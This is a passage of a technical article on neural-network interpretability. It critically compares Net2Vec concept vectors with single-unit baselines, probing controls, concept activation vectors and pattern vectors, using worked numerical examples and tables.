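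In a simple example, the concept fills cells 1 to 4 of a 3 by 3 grid whose cells are numbered 1 to 9. Unit A is active in cell 1, unit B in cells 2 to 5, and unit C in cells 5 and 6. Their weights, chosen for illustration, are 2, 1 and −1.5.

| Cells | Active units | Weighted sum | M | On the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 2, 3, 4 | B | 1 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 5 | B and C | −0.5 | 0.38 | No |
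| 6 | C | −1.5 | 0.18 | No |
| 7, 8, 9 | None | 0 | 0.50 | No |

Only cells 1 to 4 are strictly above 0.5, so the IoU is 1. The best single unit is B, which covers three of the four concept cells and one other, for an IoU of 3/5, or 0.6. In the combination, unit A adds the cell B misses and unit C removes the extra one, even though C is never active on the concept. If a value of exactly 0.5 counted, the mask would also include the three inactive cells and the IoU would fall to 4/7, or 0.57, slightly below B alone.

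### Three changes to the single-unit baseline

To test whether combinations do better than single units, Fong and Vedaldi also select the unit with the highest set IoU for each concept, whereas Network Dissection selects the best concept for each unit. They also change three details of Network Dissection's procedure.

Net2Vec's most important change is to choose the best unit on training images and report its score on held-out images. Bau and colleagues did both on the same images. With 256 units to choose from, some would score well on a rare concept by luck, and splitting the data keeps this from inflating the reported score.

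Net2Vec also applies the threshold before enlarging the map, as it does for combinations. Suppose two neighbouring grid positions have activations of 50 and 0, and the threshold is 10. Enlarging first, as Network Dissection does, keeps the interpolated values above 10 for 80% of the way to the neighbour, but for only 20% if the stronger activation is 12.5 instead of 50. Applying the threshold first turns both 50 and 12.5 into 1. A cut at 0.5 after enlarging then puts the edge halfway in either case, so how far an activation exceeds the threshold no longer affects the size of the mask.

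Finally, Fong and Vedaldi use a simpler interpolation, which saves time. Network Dissection places each activation at the centre of its receptive field, the area of the image that can influence it. Fong and Vedaldi instead stretch the grid of activations evenly over the image.

These changes make the two methods more similar but not identical. On the grid, a single unit is equivalent to a vector with one positive weight, but after enlargement their masks differ. The single-unit mask ends where the enlarged binary map drops to 0.5, about halfway to an inactive neighbour. The vector's mask continues for as long as the weighted sum is positive, which with a single positive weight is almost all the way to that neighbour. The vector's mask therefore extends about half a grid cell further on each side.

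Half a cell is a sizeable margin on a 13 by 13 grid. A unit's mask covers only 0.5% of all positions and will often be smaller than the concept, so a wider outline could raise the IoU without adding other units. Some of the advantage that Fong and Vedaldi measure for combinations may come from this. A fairer baseline would give the single unit the same threshold as the combination, or one chosen for that unit.

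### Learning to classify

For classification, Fong and Vedaldi average each raw activation map over its positions, take a weighted sum of the averages, and add a bias b:

$$f(x; w, b) = \sigma\left( b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \bar{A}_k(x) \right), \qquad \bar{A}_k(x) = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i,j} A_{ijk}(x).$$

The result is the estimated probability that the image contains the concept. Classification does not binarise the activations, so the classification vector is a direction in the space of raw activations. The bias lets the classifier give a high probability only when several units respond together, which the segmentation vector cannot do.

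The loss is an ordinary cross-entropy, with y equal to 1 for images that contain the concept and 0 for the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\,\mathbb{E}_x \big[ y \log f + (1 - y) \log (1 - f) \big].$$

Fong and Vedaldi print the loss without the minus sign needed for training to minimise it. They start with a learning rate of 0.1, a thousand times the rate for segmentation, and reduce it to 0.01 after epoch 15. The momentum, batch size and number of epochs are the same as before.

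Most concepts appear in only a small fraction of Broden's images, so a classifier could achieve high accuracy by always predicting that the concept is absent. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi draw images with and without the concept equally often during training. They also measure accuracy on a balanced set of held-out images, where chance accuracy is 50%.

Balancing positive and negative images changes how to interpret a concept vector's accuracy and outputs. Suppose a concept appears in 20 of 40,020 images, and its vector correctly classifies 90% of the images with the concept and 90% of those without it. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, but on the whole collection it would find 18 of the 20 positive images and raise about 4,000 false alarms. An output of 0.99 would correspond to a probability of only about 5%, even if the outputs were perfectly calibrated on balanced data. In training, each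 of the 20 positive images would appear 2,000 times as often as each negative one, making the positive images easy to memorise.

Averaging over positions favours widespread responses over strong local ones. In a 13 by 13 map, an activation of 50 at two positions gives an average of 0.59, while an activation of 1 at every position gives 1. A strong response to a small object can therefore contribute less to the sum than a faint response to the background.

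The two tasks also treat the surroundings of a concept differently. If photographs of sheep contain more grass than other photographs, a unit that responds to grass helps to classify them and can have a positive weight in the classification vector for "sheep". In segmentation, the grass around the sheep is a negative example, so the same unit can have a negative weight in the segmentation vector for "sheep".

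### Keeping only the largest weights

To estimate how many units a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi repeat the fits using only F units. They first learn a vector over the whole layer, keep the F units with the largest absolute weights $|w_k|$, and learn new weights for those units alone. For classification, they also learn a new bias. They try 16 values of F from 1 to 128 in the last three convolutional layers, and only F = 1 in the first two. For segmentation, they try 11 values from 1 to 224 in the last layer.

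Trying every subset is impractical, since there are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 units out of 256. Ranking the units by absolute weight requires only one extra fit for each F, but it may not find the best set. In the 3 by 3 grid, the two largest absolute weights are 2 for unit A and 1.5 for unit C, so F = 2 drops unit B. Neither A nor C is active in cells 2 to 4, so no new weights can restore those cells to the mask. The best remaining mask is cell 1 alone, and the IoU falls from 1 to 0.25.

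That is worse than B alone, which scored 0.6, and much worse than A and B together, which would mark cells 1 to 5 and score 0.8. C had a large weight only because it corrected B's mistake in cell 5, which doesn't occur without B. If F selected units reach a score, then F units are enough for that score, but a low score does not show that F units are too few, since a different set of F units might do better.

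For classification, the ranking also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling a unit's activations and halving its weight would leave the classifier's output unchanged but move the unit down the ranking. Scale affects the segmentation weights less because every binary map has the same share of ones over the probe dataset.

With F = 1, the procedure picks the unit with the largest weight, which need not be the unit that does best alone. In the grid, it picks A, with an IoU of 0.25, over B. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge that this happens for a few segmentation concepts and makes the F = 1 score differ from that of the best single unit. They also attribute the difference to the learned weight, but on the grid a positive weight on one unit cannot change the mask, and it can make a difference only through enlargement.

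For segmentation, Fong and Vedaldi search the whole layer for the best single unit and compare combinations with it. For classification, they use the top-F procedure with F = 1 and do not search for the unit that classifies best alone. The classification results may therefore understate how well a single unit can classify.

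## How many filters a concept needs and how many concepts a filter serves

Neuroscientists use the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to something very specific, such as one's grandmother's face. Four years before Net2Vec, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, looked for filters of this kind in AlexNet. By their standard, a grandmother cell for cats must fire strongly on all cats and on nothing else, so nobody can identify one just by looking at the ten images that activate a filter most.

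One study tested the 256 filters in a network's fifth convolutional layer on the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with a box drawn around each object. It recorded each filter's highest activation in each box, then scored the filter by average precision, which is high only if nearly all objects of a class rank above everything else. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had a filter that came close to such a ranking. For most other classes, precision fell sharply before the filter had detected even a modest share of the objects.

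Agrawal and colleagues counted how many filters a class needs by retraining a linear classifier on only the filters with the largest absolute weights, a procedure that Net2Vec later adopted. The table gives some of their results for the network trained on ImageNet.

| Class | Filters for 50% of full performance | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
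| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Sheep | 20 | 50 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |
| Median of all 20 classes | 10 | 40 |

The number of filters a concept needs therefore depends heavily on the performance required. For "person", one filter is enough at 50%, and fifteen are enough at 90%.

Agrawal and colleagues also listed the 50 most important filters for each class and found little overlap between the lists, although related classes shared more. They took this as further evidence that the layer spreads its information over many filters. But the overlap could not have been very low. The 20 lists contain 1,000 entries in total and there are only 256 filters, so an average filter appears in almost four lists. Even if the filters were spread as evenly as possible, two lists would share 15% of their entries on average, compared with 19.5% for lists drawn at random. Most filters can therefore serve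 several classes even when pairs of classes share few filters.

### The best unit against the combination

Fong and Vedaldi extended the comparison to 682 concepts for segmentation and 1,189 for classification. The table shows, for each convolutional layer of AlexNet, how often the combination did at least as well as the single unit on held-out images.

| Convolutional layer | Segmentation | Classification |
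|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

For some concepts, combining filters raised set IoU by up to 0.4 and classification accuracy by up to 0.5, which is the difference between chance and perfect accuracy. Even for colours, which a single early filter might be expected to capture, combinations did up to four times as well as single filters.

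The segmentation figures fall from 91.6% to 75.7%. This is more likely because single units in the first layer segment most concepts so poorly that almost any combination can match them than because early layers spread concepts over more units. One first-layer unit is the best single unit available for 25 concepts. Its IoU is 0.25 for "aquarium" and 0.21 for "swimming pool", but below 0.05 for 19 of the 25 and below 0.01 for ten. For "wave" and "base" its IoU is zero to four decimal places, so a combination that also found nothing would count as equal.

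Individual units are better by the fifth layer, and the best one outperforms the combination for about 166 of the 682 concepts. A combination could always match the best unit by putting all its weight on it, so these failures must come largely from how the weights are fitted. Fong and Vedaldi trace them to two causes. Some of the concepts have few training images, mostly between 10 and 100, and the vector overfits. Others are objects that cover less than 1% of the average image, or fewer than two positions in a 13 by 13 grid. For these, a loss that weights pixels by the size of the concept becomes unstable.

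For classification, a shortage of examples explains nearly all the failures. Of the 133 failures in the fifth layer, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100.

Concept scores also depend on how well the weights are fitted, as the fully connected layers above the convolutions show. These layers have 4,096 units each, and in Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi found that concept classification got worse there, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of optimising so many weights. Yet Agrawal and colleagues classified PASCAL images better from these layers than from the fifth convolutional layer, with a mean average precision of 74.3% against 65.6%. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, because PASCAL's 20 classes are common objects with plenty of examples, but the PASCAL result shows that the layers where Net2Vec's scores dropped do contain information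 about objects.

### Where adding filters stops helping

Fong and Vedaldi next varied F, the number of filters the vector may use. In the fifth layer, average segmentation scores peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Average classification accuracy levelled off by about 50 filters for most categories, but scenes needed only about 15 and materials needed far more. In the other convolutional layers, average accuracy also levelled off at 40 to 50 filters.

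The classification figures agree fairly well with the 40 filters that a typical PASCAL class needed to reach 90% of full performance. The segmentation figures are harder to interpret because the scores for parts and materials fell after the peak. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that learning becomes less stable with more filters to optimise. If so, a peak at 8 filters reflects how many weights this procedure can fit before its results get worse, and the network may well spread information about a wheel over many more units.

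Concepts also differ widely, which the averages don't show. Among the PASCAL classes, "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving as F grew. "Bird" and "cow" peaked at a small F and then declined slightly, while "tv monitor" declined a lot. "Bottle" and "chair" scored poorly throughout and did best with a single filter. Fong and Vedaldi blame overfitting and the fact that Broden takes its bottles and chairs from more than one image collection.

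Much of the figure of 128 for colours probably comes from the activation threshold, rather than from colour being more widely distributed than other properties. An average colour covers about 18 times the area that one unit marks, so covering it would take at least 18 units even if each fired only on that colour and no two fired in the same place. With realistic overlaps and mistakes, it would take many more. The same limit caps a single unit's IoU on an average colour at about 0.055, so even a combination that did four times as well would score only 0.22.

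This limit matters less for rarer concepts, because a unit can concentrate its active positions in the few images that contain them. It doesn't affect classification, which uses raw activations, so the classification results are better evidence that information about a concept is spread over dozens of filters. However, the single-filter baseline for classification is the unit with the largest weight, which may not be the unit that classifies best alone.

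Filters with larger weights in a combination also tend to segment the concept better on their own. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi set negative weights in the segmentation vector to zero, then correlated the units' weights with their individual set IoUs. The correlation was significant at the 1% level for 47% of concepts in the first layer and 82% in the fifth. They propose estimating a unit's contribution to a concept by either its share of the total absolute weight or its IoU divided by the combination's IoU.

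With 256 units, a correlation of only about 0.16 is statistically significant, even though it would explain less than 3% of the variation. With the first layer's 64 units, the threshold is about 0.32, so some of the rise from 47% to 82% may reflect the larger number of units. Setting negative weights to zero also removes the units that a combination uses to cancel false responses. Those units can be important to the result even when their own IoU is near zero.

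### Filters that serve several concepts

A concept can draw on many filters, and some filters also serve many concepts. Fong and Vedaldi counted how often each unit was the best one for a concept. About 15% of the first layer's units were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and a substantial share of the units in most layers were never the best for any.

These counts are weak evidence that concepts share units. Every concept has a best unit, even if that unit detects it poorly, so the fifth layer's 256 units must average 2.7 of the 682 concepts each. Stronger evidence comes from 13 fifth-layer units that had an IoU above 0.15 for several concepts, on both the training and the held-out images. That cutoff is almost four times Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. Some examples follow, with their held-out scores.

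| Unit | Concepts and IoU |
|---|---|
| 66 | Sheep 0.21, horse 0.21, cow 0.20 |
| 130 | Cat 0.26, dog 0.15 |
| 206 | Viaduct 0.17, aqueduct 0.15 |
| 32 | Swimming pool 0.31, aquarium 0.26, pool table 0.26 |
| 55 | Tunnel 0.21, washer 0.18 |
| 248 | Labyrinth 0.28, swirly 0.18, bicycle 0.18, steering wheel 0.15, paisley 0.15 |

Three of the 13 units qualify only through textures such as "dotted" and "striped", which leaves ten if textures are excluded. Textures have no masks in Broden, and Fong and Vedaldi otherwise exclude them from segmentation. If the two treated the whole image as a texture's mask, the IoU would be the share of the image that the unit marks, so these scores would not show that the unit can locate anything.

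Units are also shared between labels in different ways. A viaduct and an aqueduct can look identical, so unit 206 may respond to one kind of thing with two names. Fong and Vedaldi think that unit 66 responds to the torso of a pastoral animal, which Broden has no label for. They describe what is evidently unit 248 as responding to circular, swirly patterns. On this reading, each unit has a fairly coherent meaning and matches several labels because of Broden's vocabulary. The list is good evidence that one unit can match several labels, but much weaker evidence that a unit responds to unrelated things.

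The distinction makes little practical difference to anyone looking for sheep, because unit 66 will mark horses as well. A weighted combination could in principle subtract the units that respond to horses. But few of the sheep images used to train Net2Vec's segmentation are likely to contain horses, so marking horses would add little to the training error. The sheep vector can therefore mark horses too, as unit 66 does.

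### Images on which the best unit finds nothing

A unit can have a reasonable set IoU while missing the concept entirely in many images. Fong and Vedaldi plotted the per-image IoU for "dog" and "train" and found that learned combinations did better than the best single unit. The single unit scored zero on many images, often because none of its activations exceeded its threshold.

Maximally activating images, which most earlier visualisations relied on, can also be misleading. When images were ranked by their activation of unit 96, the best unit for "train", the first train ranked 27th. For the learned vector, Fong and Vedaldi judged most of the top images reasonable for "train", though they include buses and a washing machine.

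Net2Vec proposes a fairer way to choose examples, which is to rank the images by per-image IoU, leave out those that score zero, and show one image from each tenth of the ranking. For "dog" and "airplane", masks from the weighted combination of filters were informative for most of these images, even near the bottom of the ranking. Masks from the single filter became interpretable only in the higher tenths. This is a sensible standard for any visualisation, although leaving out the zeros hides the images where the single filter missed the concept completely.

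The number of zeros depends on the threshold as well as on the unit. An average unit is active at less than one position per image, so a unit that responds to dogs in general, but more strongly to some than to others, will miss the weaker cases. A combination can use 256 units, each with its own active positions. Agrawal and colleagues also turned activations into zeros and ones, but they counted every positive activation, which keeps about 28% of the values in the fifth layer instead of 0.5%. Classification performance then dropped only from 65.6% to 60.8%. A looser threshold might also let the single unit respond in many of the images it misses, but it would produce more false responses.

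### Other networks and later comparisons

The performance gap between single units and combinations was wider in networks trained without human labels. Fong and Vedaldi tested five such AlexNets, trained on tasks like tracking objects in video or predicting sound. In these networks, combinations improved segmentation over single units by a factor of five to six, compared with two to four in networks trained to classify images. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that self-supervised networks distribute Broden's concepts over more units.

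A ratio can exaggerate this difference, because it grows when the single unit scores poorly. An improvement from 0.02 to 0.10 is fivefold, while one from 0.08 to 0.24 is threefold but twice as large in absolute terms. Self-supervised networks may have units that match things Broden doesn't name. The supplement to Net2Vec counts "unique detectors" for each network, but it requires an IoU of 0.20 from combinations and only 0.04 from single units, so the two counts cannot be compared.

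Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, repeated the comparison on six newer networks. They mainly study a method that fits a separate vector to each image, with Net2Vec and single units as baselines. The concepts are people, vehicles and animals from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with object masks, and the scores are averages over 3,212 masks. Three of the networks are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. For these, Mikriukov and colleagues put the patches back on a grid and treat each coordinate of the patch vectors as a filter. The table gives the IoU in the last layer they tested.

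| Network | Type | Single unit | 16 largest weights | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Convolutional detector | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| MobileNetV3 | Convolutional classifier | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional classifier | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| DETR | Transformer detector | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| ViT | Transformer classifier | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| SWIN | Transformer classifier | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

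The full vector scored 2.3 to 2.8 times as high as the single unit in these layers, and it scored higher in all 17 layers with reported results. The advantage of combinations therefore extends beyond AlexNet and Broden.

Sixteen filters were far too few here, although object segmentation in AlexNet had peaked at that number. In the three convolutional networks, they recovered between a quarter and two fifths of the full vector's advantage over the single unit. In the transformers, they recovered at most a sixth, and in an earlier layer of ViT they scored 0.19, below the single unit's 0.22. The weaker results in the transformers would fit the idea that concepts align less well with single units where no ReLU acts on each coordinate separately.

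But the 16-filter version is weaker than Net2Vec's. Mikriukov and colleagues keep the 16 largest weights and set the rest to zero, whereas Fong and Vedaldi learn new weights for the filters that remain. Weights learned alongside hundreds of others can be badly wrong once the others are removed. The low scores show that one cannot simply truncate a concept vector, but they don't measure how well 16 filters could do after retraining.

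Mikriukov and colleagues also put the single unit at a disadvantage, but for a different reason. They apply a sigmoid to its activation map and cut at 0.5, which marks every pixel with a positive value. This threshold is often very loose, while Net2Vec's threshold for single units is very tight. Neither comparison uses a threshold chosen for the concept, which would add only one free parameter and might close part of the gap.

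### What controls would show

A weighted combination of the filters in AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 weights to fit, whereas using a single unit only requires choosing one of 256. Testing on held-out images can detect vectors that have memorised their training images, but it doesn't show how well the same procedure would do with an arbitrary concept or an untrained network. Fong and Vedaldi report no control with random labels or an untrained network.

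Researchers who study language models have a standard version of the first control. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang examined probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations, in their case to predict properties such as a word's part of speech. For comparison they trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

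$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe with 95% accuracy on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% accuracy is weak evidence that the network encodes grammar. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, low selectivity leaves it unclear whether the probe relies on spurious features. It doesn't show that the property is missing. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is mildly encouraging for concept vectors, which are also linear.

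In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues criticise control tasks as quite unlike real language, because the ideal solution to one is a lookup table. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a randomised network replaced the trained one. If the probe alone were responsible for learning the random labels, changing the network should not have mattered. The control therefore measures both the probe's capacity and how easily the activations let it tell words apart.

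For images, the control must assign random labels to something that recurs, as words do. Shuffling the labels of individual photographs would leave held-out accuracy near 50% whatever the network had learned, because no photograph appears in both the training and held-out sets. One could instead assign each of Broden's scenes to "yes" or "no" at random, fit a vector to this invented concept, and test it on new photographs of the same scenes. If the vector reached 80%, an accuracy of 85% for a real concept would be unimpressive.

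A good control also leaves the suspected shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on language models that might have succeeded by recognising only a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, so a probe could still exploit position but nothing else. The real probes scored on average 0.28 and 0.26 higher than this control in two models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar control for Broden would shuffle labels within each source collection, which would show how much a "bottle" vector depends on the style of the collection its bottles come from.

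Random labels are less informative when the procedure has little freedom to fit them, such as when the vector is the difference between two averages. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), which studies such vectors in language models, also compares them with random directions. It compares each result with the spread of the random directions' scores as well as their mean, since a few may do well by luck.

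Some concepts may be decodable from an untrained network, because even random filters respond to colour and edges. Agrawal and colleagues partially tested this by classifying PASCAL images from AlexNet's activations at several stages of its training. Between about one pass through ImageNet and the end of training, mean average precision rose from 33.0% to 65.6% for the fifth convolutional layer, but only from 23.0% to 24.4% for the first. Most of what a classifier can read from the first layer is therefore available after about one pass, while about half of the fifth layer's score depends on longer training. An untrained network could score lower, however, because one pass already involves a good deal of learning.

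The simplest control for segmentation is a mask that marks every pixel, which requires no network. Net2Vec computes set IoU only over images that contain the concept, so this mask's score equals the fraction of those images' pixels that the concept covers. For a concept that covers 30%, the mask scores 0.30, higher than any score in the table of shared units except the 0.31 for "swimming pool". A combination can mark large areas, which a single unit at its 0.5% threshold usually cannot do. Comparing masks of equal area would separate the benefit of choosing better pixels from that of choosing more.

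## Other ways to fit a concept vector, and what its weights mean

Net2Vec is one of several procedures that assign a weight to each unit. They differ in which activations they use, which examples they count as negative, and which objective they optimise. These choices can produce different vectors for the same concept, and they change what a large weight means.

### Classifiers for images and for positions

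Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). Fitting a CAV requires only a set of images that show the concept and a set for comparison, not masks. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) describes the construction as follows.

1. Collect n images that clearly show the concept, such as stripes.
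2. Draw N random images from the training set as negative examples. Kim and colleagues also suggest using images of a contrasting concept.
3. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart.
5. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept images.

The classifier is usually a linear support vector machine (SVM) or logistic regression, which Net2Vec uses for classification. For an SVM, each image has a label t of 1 or −1, and training minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t(w·a + b)). The loss is zero for any image far enough on the correct side of the boundary, so the images near the boundary or on the wrong side determine the fit.

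Interpretable Basis Decomposition (2018), by Bolei Zhou and colleagues, used much more detailed labels. According to Doumanoglou and colleagues, the method uses pixel-level annotations to label each grid position, taking into account the part of the image that affects the activations there. The activation vector at each position then becomes a training example. For each concept, the method trains a linear classifier to separate that concept's activation vectors from those of other concepts. The classifiers' normals form the "basis" in the method's name, although they need not be perpendicular, and there can be more or fewer of them than units.

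| Method | One training example | Negative examples | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net2Vec, segmentation | A pixel | Other pixels in images with the concept | Binary |
| Net2Vec, classification | An image | Images without the concept | Raw, averaged over positions |
| CAV | An image | Usually random images | Raw, often with all positions kept |
| Interpretable Basis Decomposition | A grid position | Positions showing other concepts | Raw |

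Interpretable Basis Decomposition is the closest of these methods to Net2Vec's segmentation, but it avoids two of Net2Vec's limitations. It works on raw activations, so its vectors are directions in activation space. Its classifiers also have a bias, so they can require two units to respond together.

### One weight per unit, or one per unit and position

A layer's output for one image has K × H × W numbers, and a classifier can treat each as a separate input. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, note that researchers often train CAVs this way. The ResNet-50 layer studied in that paper has 2,048 units, each with a 7 × 7 map, so the classifier has 100,352 weights and can give a unit a different weight at each position.

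Suppose a layer has one unit and two positions, left and right, and the dog is on the left in every training photograph that has one. The activations are (4, 0) with a dog and (0, 0) without one. A classifier can put all its weight on the left position. It then gives a photograph with a dog on the right, with activations (0, 4), the same score as a photograph without a dog.

Requiring each unit to have the same weight at every position prevents this. That weight then factors out of the sum over positions, so the classifier's score depends only on each unit's total activation, which in the example is 4 wherever the dog stands. Fitting all K × H × W weights under this constraint is the same as fitting K weights to the summed maps.

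Pooling the activations before fitting a concept vector can give a different result from pooling the vector's weights afterwards. The results are the same if the vector is a difference between average activations, because averaging over images and summing over positions can be done in either order. They generally differ if the vector comes from a classifier, because pooling the weights of the boundary that best separates the full activations need not give the boundary that best separates the pooled ones.

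Another option is to keep only the largest value in each map. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect this to make a vector insensitive to an object's size as well as its position, but they did not test this. Keeping only the largest values also weakens the connection with the weighted map, because the largest values of different units can come from different positions, so their weighted sum may not equal the weighted map's value at any position.

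In their visualisations, pooling helped with some concepts. CAVs for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly as a sign of open sky, but pooled CAVs relied on them much less.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also fit a version of Net2Vec's segmentation vector to raw activations. They shrink each mask to the size of the activation maps and train the weighted sum of the maps to predict the mask at every position. Unlike Fong and Vedaldi, they include images without the concept, so training penalizes a sheep vector that responds to meadows without sheep.

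Even with pooling, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues have far more weights than training images, because they use only 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept. Without pooling, logistic regression classified every training image correctly for all 148 concepts. When a vector separates the training images perfectly and large weights aren't penalised, the fit has no best solution, because lengthening the vector always lowers the loss. They therefore interpret only the vector's direction, but that also depends on the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, as a linear SVM does, while Adam, a popular alternative, reaches significantly different solutions, so with this few images a unit's weight partly reflects the choice of optimiser.

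### Predicting activations from the label

A classifier predicts the label from the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose doing the reverse, an idea they take from Haufe and colleagues' 2014 work on brain imaging. Let t be 1 if an image shows the concept and 0 if it does not. For each unit, they fit a separate linear regression,

$$a_k = h_k t + b_k + \text{error},$$

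and the slopes form a vector with the solution

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}.$$

For yes/no labels, this is just a difference of means. Let p be the share of images with the concept, $\mu^+$ their mean activation vector, and $\mu^-$ the mean of the rest. Then

$$\mathrm{cov}(a,t) = p\mu^+ - p\big(p\mu^+ + (1-p)\mu^-\big) = p(1-p)(\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

The variance of t is p(1 − p), which cancels and leaves

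$$h = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

This vector, called the pattern vector, describes how the average activations differ between images with and without the concept. A separating vector, such as a CAV from a classifier, is chosen to tell the two sets of images apart. Both turn activations into a score by the same weighted sum, so they are easy to confuse.

However, the weights in pattern vectors and separating vectors have different meanings. Each entry of a pattern vector depends only on its own unit, while a weight in a separating vector also depends on what all the other units contribute.

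The pattern vector and the classifier's weight vector also respond differently to scale. If one unit's activations become 1,000 times larger, its entry in the pattern vector also becomes 1,000 times larger. Pahde and colleagues prove that its weight in logistic regression without a penalty becomes 1,000 times smaller. The classifier still makes the same predictions, but its weight vector points in a different direction.

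### A large weight on a unit that carries no information

A two-unit example shows how far the vectors can diverge. Suppose the concept adds 1 to unit 1 and nothing to unit 2. A distractor, meaning anything unrelated to the concept, such as the brightness of the background, adds equal amounts to both units.

| Image | Distractor | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score with (1, −1) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
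| Concept | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Concept | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| No concept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No concept | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The mean activations are (4, 3) with the concept and (3, 3) without it, so the pattern vector is (1, 0), which is exactly what the concept adds. But this vector is a poor detector here, because the image with the concept and a weak distractor scores 2, while the image with only a strong distractor scores 5. No threshold can therefore classify all four images correctly.

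The separating vector (1, −1) subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, which removes the distractor and leaves a score of 1 with the concept and 0 without it. A linear SVM trained on these four images finds this direction, which is 45 degrees from the pattern vector (a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71).

Unit 2 has half of the total absolute weight in the separating vector, yet its activations are the same with and without the concept. Fong and Vedaldi suggested estimating a unit's contribution to a concept from its share of the absolute weight, which here would credit half of the concept to a unit with no information about it. Their alternative, which compares a unit's own IoU with that of the combination, is less vulnerable to this error because it tests each unit alone.

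The same thing can happen with binary activations. In the earlier 3 by 3 grid, unit C had a third of the total absolute weight only because it cancelled another unit's false response. Such a weight shows that the detector depends on the unit, but not that the unit represents the concept.

Moving activations along each vector also has a different effect. Adding the pattern vector to (1, 1), an image without the concept, gives (2, 1), the activations of an image with the concept and the same distractor. Adding the separating vector gives (2, 0), which in this layer would mean twice the usual amount of the concept and no distractor. This difference matters for TCAV scores, which measure how a network's output responds to movement along a CAV, and for attempts to correct a model by suppressing a direction.

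However, the pattern vector removes a distractor only if the distractor is equally common in images with and without the concept. Suppose the strong distractor appears in three quarters of the images with the concept and one quarter of the others. The difference of means becomes (3, 2), so unit 2 gets 40% of the weight, even though (1, −1) still separates the images perfectly.

### Noise and penalties bring the vectors together

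The divergence is largest when the distractor is the only source of variation. Usually each unit also has some noise of its own, and subtracting unit 2 then adds that unit's noise to the score. Pahde and colleagues derive the weight on unit 2 that makes the score vary least. If the distractor has variance D in each unit and the independent noise has variance σ², the weight relative to unit 1 is

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{D}{D + \sigma^2}.$$

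| Independent noise | Weight on unit 2 | Unit 2's share of absolute weight | Cosine with the pattern vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 50% | 0.71 |
| As large as the distractor | −0.5 | 33% | 0.89 |
| Nine times as large | −0.1 | 9% | 0.995 |

A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. Ridge regression predicts the label by least squares and penalises the squared weights. A penalty of λ changes the direction of the separating vector in the same way as adding independent noise of variance λ to every unit. As λ grows, the separating vector turns towards the pattern vector. Researchers often choose λ for accuracy or convenience, but it also determines where a classifier's weight vector falls between the unpenalised separating vector and the pattern vector.

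Classifier vectors and pattern vectors can differ little in practice. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a surprisingly high average cosine similarity between them for 148 objects from the Broden dataset, and their visualisations of the two were typically indistinguishable.

They did not use a penalty, but their small training sets may explain the similarity. When there are many more weights than images, a classifier with the widest possible margin tends to give every image a similar influence, so the result is close to a difference of means. The two-unit example, by contrast, has enough images to determine exactly how the distractor behaves.

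### A test with known directions

For most concepts, nobody knows the correct direction. Pahde and colleagues added concepts to images or removed them in three datasets, so that they could measure the correct direction for those concepts.

- **Skin lesions.** They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs.
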